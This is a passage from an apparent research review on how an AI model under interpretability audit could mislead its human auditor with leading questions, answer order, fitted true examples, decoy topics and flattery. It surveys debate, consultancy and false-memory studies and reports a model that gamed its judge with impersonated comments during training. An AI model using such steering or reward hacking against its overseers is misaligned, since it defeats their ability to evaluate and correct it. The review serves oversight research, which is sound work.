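Most of these experiments tested students, voters or children, who answered quickly and often from memory. An interpreter can take notes, reread the conversation and test a claim before she accepts it, including a claim that the model's question takes for granted. Schaeffer and Presser (2003), in *The Science of Asking Questions*, say that order effects may be weaker when people read the questions themselves than when an interviewer reads them aloud.

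Written material and professional experience may not be enough to prevent order effects. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Participants read them on paper, wherever and whenever they liked. Each of the six cases had one part that pointed to guilt and another that pointed to innocence, and the researchers varied which came first. The part that came last had more influence on the final rating of guilt, though an ideal reasoner would have reached the same conclusion in either order.

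The lawyers and judges were not clearly better than the laypeople at resisting this, but the groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. They also couldn't check whether people had read the two parts in the intended order or gone back to the first. They found the same effects in a later laboratory study.

Participants also rated some of the suspects halfway through, which pushed their final rating further in the direction of the second part. People who rated the suspect after the incriminating evidence and then read the rest ended up thinking him less guilty than people who read the same two parts without rating him halfway. A model could exploit this by asking "How does that look to you so far?" after its weakest answers and then moving on to its best ones. The question would seem considerate, and a model needs to ask questions like it to keep track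 of what the interpreter thinks.

Some of these effects are small. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which mock jurors put the probability of guilt at 72% when the weak defence case came last and 75% when the strong prosecution case came last. A three-point shift would change a juror's verdict only if the juror was already close to the threshold for conviction. Wojciechowski and colleagues also mention a medical diagnosis task in which the order of information affected family doctors' judgements, but the effect disappeared when other researchers presented the information differently.

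Rereading the conversation can't show the interpreter what it left out, and her notes may repeat the model's assumptions. For instance, she may have filed a dozen replies under "cautious advice" because the model used that phrase.

### Remedies and how well they work

Neutral wording is the simplest remedy, and Loftus measured how well it works. She showed 150 people a film taken from inside a car. Fifty of them then answered questions that presupposed things not in the film, such as whether they had seen "the children getting on the school bus". Another 50 answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and the rest answered neither kind. A week later, all of them answered the direct questions. The share of false reports was 29.2% after the loaded questions, 15.6% after the direct ones and 8.4% with neither. Direct wording therefore removed about two thirds of the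 effect, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. An auditor can rewrite the model's suggestions in the same way. For example, she could replace "Shall we look at why my fund advice is so cautious?" with "What would you recommend to these five customers?" and compare the answers with those of a human adviser.

Keeping questions neutral for a whole interview takes some discipline. Police and social workers in several countries interview children using a structured protocol, which moves from open invitations such as "Tell me what happened" to specific questions only when necessary. Michael Lamb and colleagues reported in 2007 that interviewers who followed it used at least three times as many open questions and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice ones. Pew also generally puts open-ended questions about national problems near the beginning of its surveys, before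 other questions can suggest answers. Open questions keep the interviewer's assumptions out of the answers, but they also let a model that is being interviewed choose the topic. An auditor therefore needs specific questions as well, preferably ones she wrote before the conversation.

Warnings work fairly well against misinformation. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay found that telling people afterwards that they had received misleading information reduced its effect to less than half. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) found that leading questions had much less influence when they seemed to come from someone with a stake in the case. Telling auditors that a model may have a stake in the verdict would probably help too. But participants in the warning studies learned that something they had heard was wrong, while an auditor knows only that something might be wrong. If she discounts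 everything the model suggests, she also loses the accurate hints, such as the question about the stop sign.

Pollsters randomize the order of questions to spread its effect evenly across the issues, so that no issue gains an advantage in the overall result. In one survey about cutting the US budget deficit, Pew Research Center found that question order affected the answers, but protecting Social Security and Medicare ranked higher regardless of its position. Randomizing doesn't make any one person less susceptible, and a single auditor hears the questions in only one order, so the effect can't be averaged out.

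An organisation with enough auditors could give them the same answers in different orders and compare their verdicts. If one order led half of them to approve a model and another led 60% to do so, the organisation would need nearly 400 auditors per order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two auditors who disagree after reading the answers in opposite orders should discuss why, but order may not be the reason. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* reports that when Jenke and King asked people the same yes-or-no question twice in one survey, with a few unrelated questions in between, about a quarter changed their answer.

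## Experiments in which an AI system asks the questions or picks the examples

In most experiments on question wording and order, a person wrote the questions beforehand and nobody reacted to the answers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference it makes when a chatbot reacts to the answers. They adapted experiments on leading questions by Elizabeth Loftus, who was part of the team.

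### An AI police interviewer

The 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop, and couldn't pause it. They then took a short break to play Pac-Man. One group of 50 answered no questions. Another 50 filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that went on to the next one after each answer. The fourth group's chatbot also used GPT-4 to comment on their answers.

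The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to back up the false details. When one participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot said this was correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' car, and praised the participant's attention to detail. After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the film, and nearly all answered them again a week later.

| Procedure | False details accepted on the same day | A week later |
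|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4's comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, so people in the last group accepted 1.8 of them on average.

On the first day, the difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could easily have been due to chance, so the chat window itself had no clear effect. But people who received GPT-4's comments accepted significantly more false details than either of the other questioned groups. Loftus says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

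The experiment can't show which part of the feedback mattered, because the chatbot approved of wrong answers, repeated the false details, invented new ones and contradicted people who were right. When one participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing one. A model that steers with true answers couldn't make such comments, but it could still say "Yes, that's right" whenever the auditor reached a true but incomplete conclusion. The experiment did not test the effect of honest approval alone.

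Within a week, the gap between the last group and the people who had answered no questions shrank from 26 points to 16, because the people who had answered no questions now accepted nearly twice as many false details. The first memory test may have caused some of this increase, since it included questions about the false details, such as the tattoo, for everyone. Chan and colleagues also report that people were more confident in their false memories after the GPT-4 interview. But every false memory scored at least 1 on their confidence scale, and three of the four group averages were below 1. The averages must therefore include zeros where people had no false memory, so they partly reflect how many false memories people had, as well as how confident they were.

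In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read a news article. Some then read a summary by GPT-4o, some discussed the article with it, and some did neither. Half of the summaries and discussions were honest, and half mixed in false points. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had the misleading discussions remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summaries had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

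False content therefore seems to do more harm when it is delivered in conversation, while honest conversation did no comparable damage. The misled group was also the least confident in its memories, unlike the people the police chatbot praised. An auditor who feels unsure afterwards at least has a reason to reread the conversation.

### True examples that fit a wrong guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that an agreeable AI system can mislead people just by choosing true examples that fit what they already think.

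Suppose 100 auditors each think there is a 60% chance that a model is cautious and a 40% chance that it is bold. A cautious model gives careful replies two times in three, and a bold one does so one time in three. The auditors guess in proportion to these odds, so 60 tell the model "cautious" and 40 tell it "bold". The model then shows each auditor one of its replies, chosen as if her guess were right.

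About 53 of the auditors see a careful reply (two thirds of the 60 and one third of the 40). If they take it for a random example, it raises their belief in "cautious" from 60% to 75%. The other 47 see a careless reply, which lowers theirs to about 43%. The average is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. For any hypothesis h, averaged over all the guesses and examples,

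average of P(h | old evidence, new example) = P(h | old evidence).

This is because the fitted examples appear exactly as often as the auditors expect, so on average they can't change the auditors' beliefs.

Individual auditors' beliefs do change, though. An auditor who sticks with her guess and keeps asking for examples gets more that fit it, until she is almost certain. Whatever the model is really like, 60 auditors end up sure that it is cautious and 40 sure that it is bold. If it is bold, still only 40 are right, but the other 60 are now certain of something false. With enough random examples, nearly all 100 would have reached the right answer.

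The auditors in this argument are not biased towards their own guesses and make only the naive listener's mistake. An auditor who knew that the model had fitted the examples to her guess would stay at 60%. The average stays the same only because the auditors guess each explanation in proportion to its probability. If all 100 auditors named the more likely explanation, all 100 would end up certain that the model was cautious.

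Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason's participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and proposed other sets of three to work out the rule. Most proposed sets that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up" might try 8-10-12 and hear that it fitted, but the real rule was only that the numbers went up.

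In the new version, an AI system (GPT-5.1) supplied the sets, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. The 557 participants saw three sets, starting with 2-4-6, so the system had only two chances to influence them. After each set, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| How the system chose the next numbers | Example if the guess was "goes up by 2" | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
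|---|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | Did not depend on the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confirming examples also fitted the true rule, "all even". For instance, 8-10-12 fits both "all even" and "goes up by 2", so it can't show which rule is correct. People who saw such examples became more confident, though most of them stayed wrong. This experiment is much closer to steering with true answers than the robbery experiment was.

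The same thing can happen in an audit whenever the auditor's guess is narrower than the truth. Suppose the pension auditor notices that the model sometimes recommends the company's own funds, and guesses that it does so when customers ask about them. The model shows her five genuine conversations where this happened. It also recommends these funds to beginners who never asked about them, but she could read fifty conversations with customers who did ask without discovering this.

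Users of the default chatbot, which had not been told to agree with people, did about as badly as those whose examples fitted their guess. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for support, or that training has rewarded it for agreeing. A fifth group used a version instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so open flattery did no visible extra harm.

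The gap between the default chatbot and the random examples is far too large to be chance, although this comparison was not planned in advance. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, but the group's success rate would still be about 25% if all of them were counted as failures. In a planned comparison, more people found the rule with contradicting examples than with confirming ones, but that difference could be chance.

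Random examples did better than examples chosen to contradict the guess. One possible reason is that 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but suggests "goes up in equal steps", whereas random even numbers break many patterns at once. An auditor who asks a model for counterexamples to her theory may therefore learn less than from a random sample of its replies. She can also ask for examples before revealing what she suspects, so that the model can't fit them to her guess. However, it may be able to infer the guess from her earlier questions.

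The puzzle took about five minutes, with little at stake, and participants couldn't propose numbers of their own. An auditor can run her own tests, but so could the participants in Wason's experiment, and they mostly chose tests that fitted their guess.

### Suggested searches

People also narrow their own searches. Research by Leung and Urminsky, cited by Batista and Griffiths, shows that people often search for something like "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would give them a fairer picture. Search engines then suggest further queries, much as a model might suggest the auditor's next question.

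In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein (2023) tested whether such suggestions can change how people vote. The 340 participants were Americans who knew little about the two candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard. They read a paragraph about each candidate, said whom they preferred and then spent up to 15 minutes on a simulated search engine. Three of the four groups began by clicking one of four suggested searches about one candidate. Clicking a positive suggestion brought up results with pages favouring that candidate at the top, and clicking a negative one reversed the order. The fourth group saw no suggestions and went straight to results that favoured one candidate.

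The number of people who would vote for the candidate rose by 48.9% with four positive suggestions and fell by 40.5% with four negative ones. But it also rose by 39.6% in the group without suggestions, so the order of the search results can explain the shift by itself. The suggestions mattered because the experimenters had made them determine which order people saw. No group clicked a suggestion and then saw balanced results, so the experiment doesn't show what a suggestion does on its own.

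The indirect effect is the greater risk for an auditor, because a suggested question matters mainly for the answers it leads to. The experiment also shows that people's choices among suggestions are partly predictable. When three suggestions were positive and one was negative, the negative one got 45% of the clicks. A model could exploit this by offering the auditor one alarming but harmless topic among several dull ones.

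Epstein concludes that suggestions could in theory turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90 to 10. The figures don't support this, because they measure growth in a candidate's number of supporters. A rise of 48.9% takes 50 supporters to about 74. The 90-to-10 figure comes from adding the shifts in two separate groups.

The same group found the basic result again in a second experiment. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in a paper also called *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, tested 661 people and reported a rise of 35.6% after positive suggestions and a fall of 43.4% after negative ones. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, also repeated the underlying effect of ranking, finding a shift of 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in an earlier experiment. Epstein took part in all of this work, so these repeats aren't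 independent replications.

In the ranking study, an alert about the biased order reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. Noticing the bias without an alert may not help, since Epstein reports that in earlier work people who noticed it shifted further than those who didn't. An auditor would therefore do better with a specific warning, such as a list of the topics the model has steered towards, than by just resolving to be careful.

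Suggesting words to people as they write can also change their opinions. In two experiments reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues while a biased AI system suggested how to continue their text. Their attitudes moved towards the system's position, and most of them were unaware of it. This gives the pension auditor a reason to decline the model's offer to write up her findings, even if she plans to edit the draft.

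### Questions that help people think

Questions from an AI system can also make people more careful. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations phrased as statements with explanations phrased as questions. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a patient who has a headache. The system can state that the headache means the patient has flu, or ask whether it does.

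MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* describes an experiment in which 210 participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got ordinary explanations or no help. They also wanted to check more sources before making up their minds. The question leaves people to work out the last step themselves, which is the step that fails in the flu example.

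The benefit depends on which step the question is about. To protect a weak argument, a model could ask an equally thoughtful question about one of the argument's sound steps. The participants could also see the flawed statement, whereas the pension auditor's problem is a subject that has not come up.

A later experiment, *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), found no clear benefit. In it, 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with an AI system's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of extra support. Before they received any extra support, people who had been right gave up their correct answer in 94 of the 203 cases where the system's suggestion was wrong.

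As support, 18 of the participants received AI-generated questions that prompted them to reflect on the suggestion. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and there was only a weak sign that they engaged more with the task. Chen and colleagues think the questions may have overloaded people, but a group of 18 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The paper's text reports that the questions significantly reduced trust, but its table of results shows no significant change.

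Fischer and colleagues developed a list of question types for professionals who use machine recommendations, but left testing them for later. Such a list might help an auditor because the model under study did not write it. At fixed points in the conversation, she could pick a question from the list, such as "What else should we consider?" She should first answer it herself or ask a colleague, because asking the model would let it choose the next topic again.

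### Questions, facts and flattery

Many experiments measure how much AI systems change people's minds, but they mostly vary what the system says. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed AI answers to 304 people, varying how detailed the answers were and how confident they sounded. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also changed beliefs, but led fewer people to switch sides.

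*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of questions. In the study, 616 people in Britain rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was instructed to hold that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was instructed to hold the opposite one. The model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position, so a model can shift opinion in a consistent direction without having a goal in the conversation.

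The researchers also had another AI system look for questions that took a premise for granted and led the user to confirm it. These were more common when the model argued "too far", which was the less persuasive side. New evidence was more common on the other side, where it appeared in 98% of conversations. Facts may persuade people while loaded questions don't, or the model may have turned to loaded questions because it had a weaker case. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't assign loaded questions at random.

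Sycophancy, defined as protecting the user's feelings and avoiding real challenge, appeared in 87% to 98% of the conversations. It had no measurable link with how far opinions moved, though a link would have been hard to detect because so few conversations were free of sycophancy. People found the sycophantic conversations more persuasive, so an auditor's sense of how much a model has influenced her may be unreliable.

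*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the worry about sycophancy. Its 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 decision tasks, such as choosing how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system or did not, and then decided. The system was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected this to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

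The conversations brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Accuracy also improved in tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the system much more sycophantic, the conversations brought choices together less, but still did not leave them further apart than no conversation did. They think people expect some flattery and allow for it. Frequent users of AI moved further from their first leaning than other people did, which fits that explanation.

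This result is consistent with the number puzzle, because the two systems gave people different information. The sycophantic adviser still mentioned facts and some arguments on the other side, and choices moved closer together when it mentioned more of these. Someone who saw only 8-10-12 had no such facts. An auditor may learn to discount a model's praise, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have done, but this won't supply the examples the model left out.

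The number of questions the adviser asked was unrelated to how far choices converged. This finding is only correlational, because the number wasn't assigned at random, and it doesn't show whether the adviser's choice of questions mattered.

Controlled comparisons have isolated some parts of questioning. The online form in the robbery experiment shows the effect of false assumptions inside questions, and Danry and colleagues show the effect of asking instead of telling. The number puzzle isolates the choice of true examples. None of these experiments varies which honest questions an AI system chooses while keeping the facts the same. That is hard to do because a question on a new topic brings up new facts.

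One solution would be to pair the participants, with the first person following the model's suggested questions and the second reading the same answers as a plain list of facts. If both reach the same wrong conclusion, the selection of facts is enough to explain it, and the auditor needs a better sample. If only the first person goes wrong, the conversation itself caused the error, and a colleague who reads the answers without the chat could catch it.

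## Experiments with people judging AI debates and single AI advisers

In consultancy, a judge questions a single adviser who has no opponent. Of the arrangements researchers have tested, this is the closest to an interpreter questioning one model. The judge chooses the questions, so the adviser can steer the judge only through its answers.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried this with human advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that only the adviser had read. The adviser was randomly assigned to defend the right answer or the wrong one. In each round, the judge could ask anything, and the adviser replied in up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of verified quotations. A typical story was 27,700 characters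 long, so the quotations in one round could reveal at most 1.8% of it. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round.

Judges chose the right answer in 74% of consultancies, where a single adviser defended one answer. They were right in 84% of debates, where a second adviser defended the other answer and the two split the same amount of space. The debates were also about a third shorter. In consultancies, advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge about 40% of the time.

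Michael and colleagues traced the mistake to an adviser who had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. A judge could ask about the right part of the story and still not see the decisive lines, because the adviser chose what to quote. An auditor who chooses her own questions could likewise be steered by the answers if the model were less forthcoming than the one in the pension example. If she asked what it recommends to beginners, it could truthfully reply that this depends on their goals and attitude to risk, then spend the rest of its answer on risk.

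Judges also stopped too early in a third of the debates they got wrong. They ended the session after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning. An auditor who has just changed her mind about a model should probably ask a few more questions before writing her verdict.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The team began the consultancies about four months after the debates, so it did not randomly assign judges to the two formats from the start. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges did about equally well in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet as good as people at deceiving or arguing.

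### More confident but no more accurate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 decisions from people in five set-ups. Each person chose between two statements about a technical subject. One pair, for example, was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only paid for research into them. People gave an answer, went through three rounds with one adviser or two debaters, and answered again. The results for the two basic set-ups were as follows:

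| | One adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right afterwards | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
| Average confidence before (0 to 100) | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence afterwards | 73 | 68 |

The single adviser made people much more confident without making them more accurate. It did influence their answers, since 34 of the 80 people changed theirs. But it defended the false statement in about half the sessions, so someone who always believed it would have been right about half the time.

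People questioned the single adviser in a live chat but read the debates as finished transcripts. Only the people who read debates improved, even though they could not ask questions. The groups differed in format as well as in the number of advisers, and taking part in a conversation may itself raise confidence. The debate group also started from a lower level, which left it more room to improve, and the gap between the final scores is small enough to be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that so few people abandoned a correct answer.

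*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern when people judged claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the exchange, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with a debate. The paper also reports that, across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10% more than a single adviser did. People sceptical of the scientific consensus gained less from debate than people with mainstream views.

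An auditor's growing confidence while talking to one model is therefore poor evidence that she is learning the truth about it. Confidence was more informative after a debate. In Carro and colleagues' data, people were right in 61% of all their judgements after a debate, and in 74% of those they made with a confidence of at least 75.

Combining several people's verdicts may also help. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When people discussed the debate instead, their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organisation with several auditors would do well to collect their verdicts before they discuss the case.

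### AI systems as judges

Language models benefited much less from debate than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything. Its accuracy fell to 76.6% after questioning a single adviser and to 78.9% after a debate, although the drop after debate could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

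The order of the arguments explains much of the small models' poor performance. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. Carro and colleagues add that the larger models could probably already answer many of the questions correctly, so a debate could help them only a little.

These differences matter for Kim and colleagues' proposal to test agentic interpretability with language models in place of people. A developer who tested a questioning procedure on Claude Sonnet 4 could reject it even though it helps people. The developer could also approve a procedure that misleads people, since people became more confident after talking to a single adviser, while Sonnet became less confident.

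### Misleading arguments from true facts

The advisers in Carro and colleagues' experiment often had to defend falsehoods. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to steering with true statements. In debates about four detective stories, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story but could interpret them differently.

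The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches using one of four techniques: anchoring, in which the debater kept returning to its own opening account of the case; fallacies, such as a false choice between two options; technical jargon; and extra length. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, with or without one of these techniques, and named the culprit.

On average, the techniques moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people saw each technique.

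The average combines very different results for the two speakers. In the unaltered debates, 71% of people sided with the first speaker. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a technique, so the technique brought no visible gain. When the second speaker used one, the first speaker's share fell to 50%. Liu and colleagues assume in their statistical model that the techniques help both speakers equally, which these figures do not support. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, though, so the comparison is rough.

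Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect, keeping an altered version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of techniques that had already swayed an AI judge, and typical jargon probably has a smaller effect. But a developer who trained a model to persuade AI judges would be selecting arguments in much the same way.

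People were right 63% of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This gap could come from the speaking order or from the stories themselves, because the order was the same in every version of a given story. There were only four stories, and the two in which the truthful debater spoke first may have been easier.

One of the stories, about a stolen diamond necklace, shows how a true fact can mislead people without either debater having to invent anything. The thief wore pointed heels that left marks in the carpet, and an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 13 people who explained their verdict in terms of who had the opportunity to take the necklace, only 2 were right. Many of the others chose the colonel because of his pockets. Of the 34 who relied on physical evidence, 29 were right.

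### Noticing the manipulation

Only 88 of the 297 people who read an altered debate later identified the manipulated side correctly. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were no more accurate about the culprit than everyone else. Familiarity with the technique made no difference to how often people followed it.

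Looking for contradictions seems more promising, but the evidence is very thin. Among people who explained their verdict in an altered debate, 8 cited an inconsistency in someone's story. Only 2 of them chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the other 188 (63%). All 8 had read the easiest of the four stories, which may explain the difference. Attention to physical evidence was associated with greater accuracy, but people who relied on it still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

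Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could use a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they have not tested one. Such a checklist would direct an auditor to weaknesses in what the model said, but the auditor would need a separate list for what it did not mention.

### When an opponent helps

An opponent seems to help only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments in which one AI system solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

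In three of the five pairings of models, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with the critic than with only the first system. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairings also checked the solution far less often after a critique, and merely summarized the critique instead. An auditor who brings in a critic may be tempted to do the same, and should test its objections herself.

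A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds also made no significant difference to accuracy. The judges in that test were AI models that could see the problems in full, so the result is weak evidence about an auditor who has to discover the problem.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI advisers cooperate instead of debating as opponents. Two advisers who disagreed about a difficult exam question looked for the exact point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and when both advisers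 settle on a wrong answer, the judge will almost always accept it.

### Training with an opponent

A model rewarded for convincing a judge during training may learn misleading habits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. A Gemini model was trained on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward rose with how often the judge accepted it. The other version added a critic, trained from the same model and rewarded whenever the judge rejected the solution.

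Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at recognizing correct answers, and the model's accuracy did not decline. The model solved 74.7% of new problems at its best, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The impersonation did not appear. An opponent can therefore discourage at least some misleading presentation, even when the judge is weaker than both sides.

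The critic also developed bad habits. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic still quibbled over the wording of problems. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned points only by opposing solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first model reply improved the judge's performance, although that model used capital letters and accusations in its replies.

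Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. An auditor could apply this by asking a critic for one short objection that quotes the conversation, then checking the quotation. The researchers used mathematics questions, which have correct answers, so they could measure how much the judge was misled. They note that judges may find persuasive nonsense harder to spot on questions without a correct answer.

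### A question and two answers

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the question, so the judge never had to work out what to ask about. The researchers usually supplied the possible answers too: two readings of a story, two statements about supersonic flight or two suspects. In a consultancy, the judge also knew which answer the adviser was defending, and so knew which way to discount its arguments. An auditor often has to work out what to ask about without knowing which answer the model is defending.

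If researchers ran the pension audit as one of these experiments, they would give the judge the yes-or-no question of whether the model recommends the company's own funds to beginners. Thinking to ask that question is the difficult part of the audit. An auditor who already had it could pose as a few beginners and find the answer within minutes.

If the question were just whether to approve the model, an opponent would have to bring up beginners itself. None of these experiments used a question that broad, so their accuracy figures don't show how often an opponent would do this.

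Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment with science fiction stories. They would tell judges only that one character had done something that should disqualify that character from a job. The judges would then try to find out what it was by questioning an adviser that had read the story and had to answer truthfully. For half the judges, the adviser would also suggest what to ask next. If fewer of these judges than of the others asked about what the character had done, the suggestions would have steered them away from it.

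## Studies of financial auditors who rely on explanations from the company they audit

Accounting researchers have run an experiment much like this one on financial auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are accurate. When a figure looks odd, an auditor usually has to ask the company's managers about it, who know the books better than she does and whose bonuses may depend on the result. An auditor who questions an AI model is in a similar position if the model has more information about its own behaviour than she does and gains from her approval.

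Much of this research concerns analytical procedures, in which the auditor estimates what a figure should be, compares the estimate with the company's figure and investigates any large difference.

### When managers suggest where to look

Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, tested whether managers can hide an error by drawing auditors' attention to another part of the accounts. A former manager at a technology company had described a similar tactic. When auditors found corrections that would lower profit, the manager pointed them to others that would raise it.

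The 76 auditors in the experiment had four years' experience on average. They reviewed the accounts of an invented cardboard box maker and listed any that might contain an error. The company had understated its staff costs by about $450,000, which let it beat a profit forecast it would otherwise have missed. Luippold split the error between four entries to make it harder to spot, but each part was still more than twice the size that counted as important in this audit.

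For 38 of the auditors, the case notes included a warning from management about a different area. Management said that the employee who kept the records of long-term assets, such as equipment, had left, and that her replacement came from the factory floor with very little accounting experience. Nothing suggested that this was untrue, and it was a sensible reason to check those assets. Luippold also planted two easy-to-find errors in the asset records for about half of the auditors who got the warning and about half of those who did not. The errors cancelled each other out, so they did not affect profit.

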